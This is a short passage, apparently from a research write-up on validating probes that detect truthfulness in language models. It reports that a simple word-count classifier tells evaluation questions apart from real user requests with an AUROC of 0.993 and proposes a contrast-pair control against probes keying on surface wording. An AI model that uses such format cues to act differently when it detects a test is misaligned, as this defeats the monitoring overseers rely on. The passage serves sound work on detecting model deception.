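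Shuffling can't rule out that a probe relies on a real feature other than truth that happens to predict the answer. Noël found that a simple classifier based on word counts distinguished the test questions from real user requests with an AUROC of 0.993, so a probe could have scored well by detecting their format. For contrast pairs, researchers could train a similar classifier to predict the correct answer from the words of the question, then test the probe on the questions this classifier gets wrong. A probe that relies on the same words should fail on those questions too.
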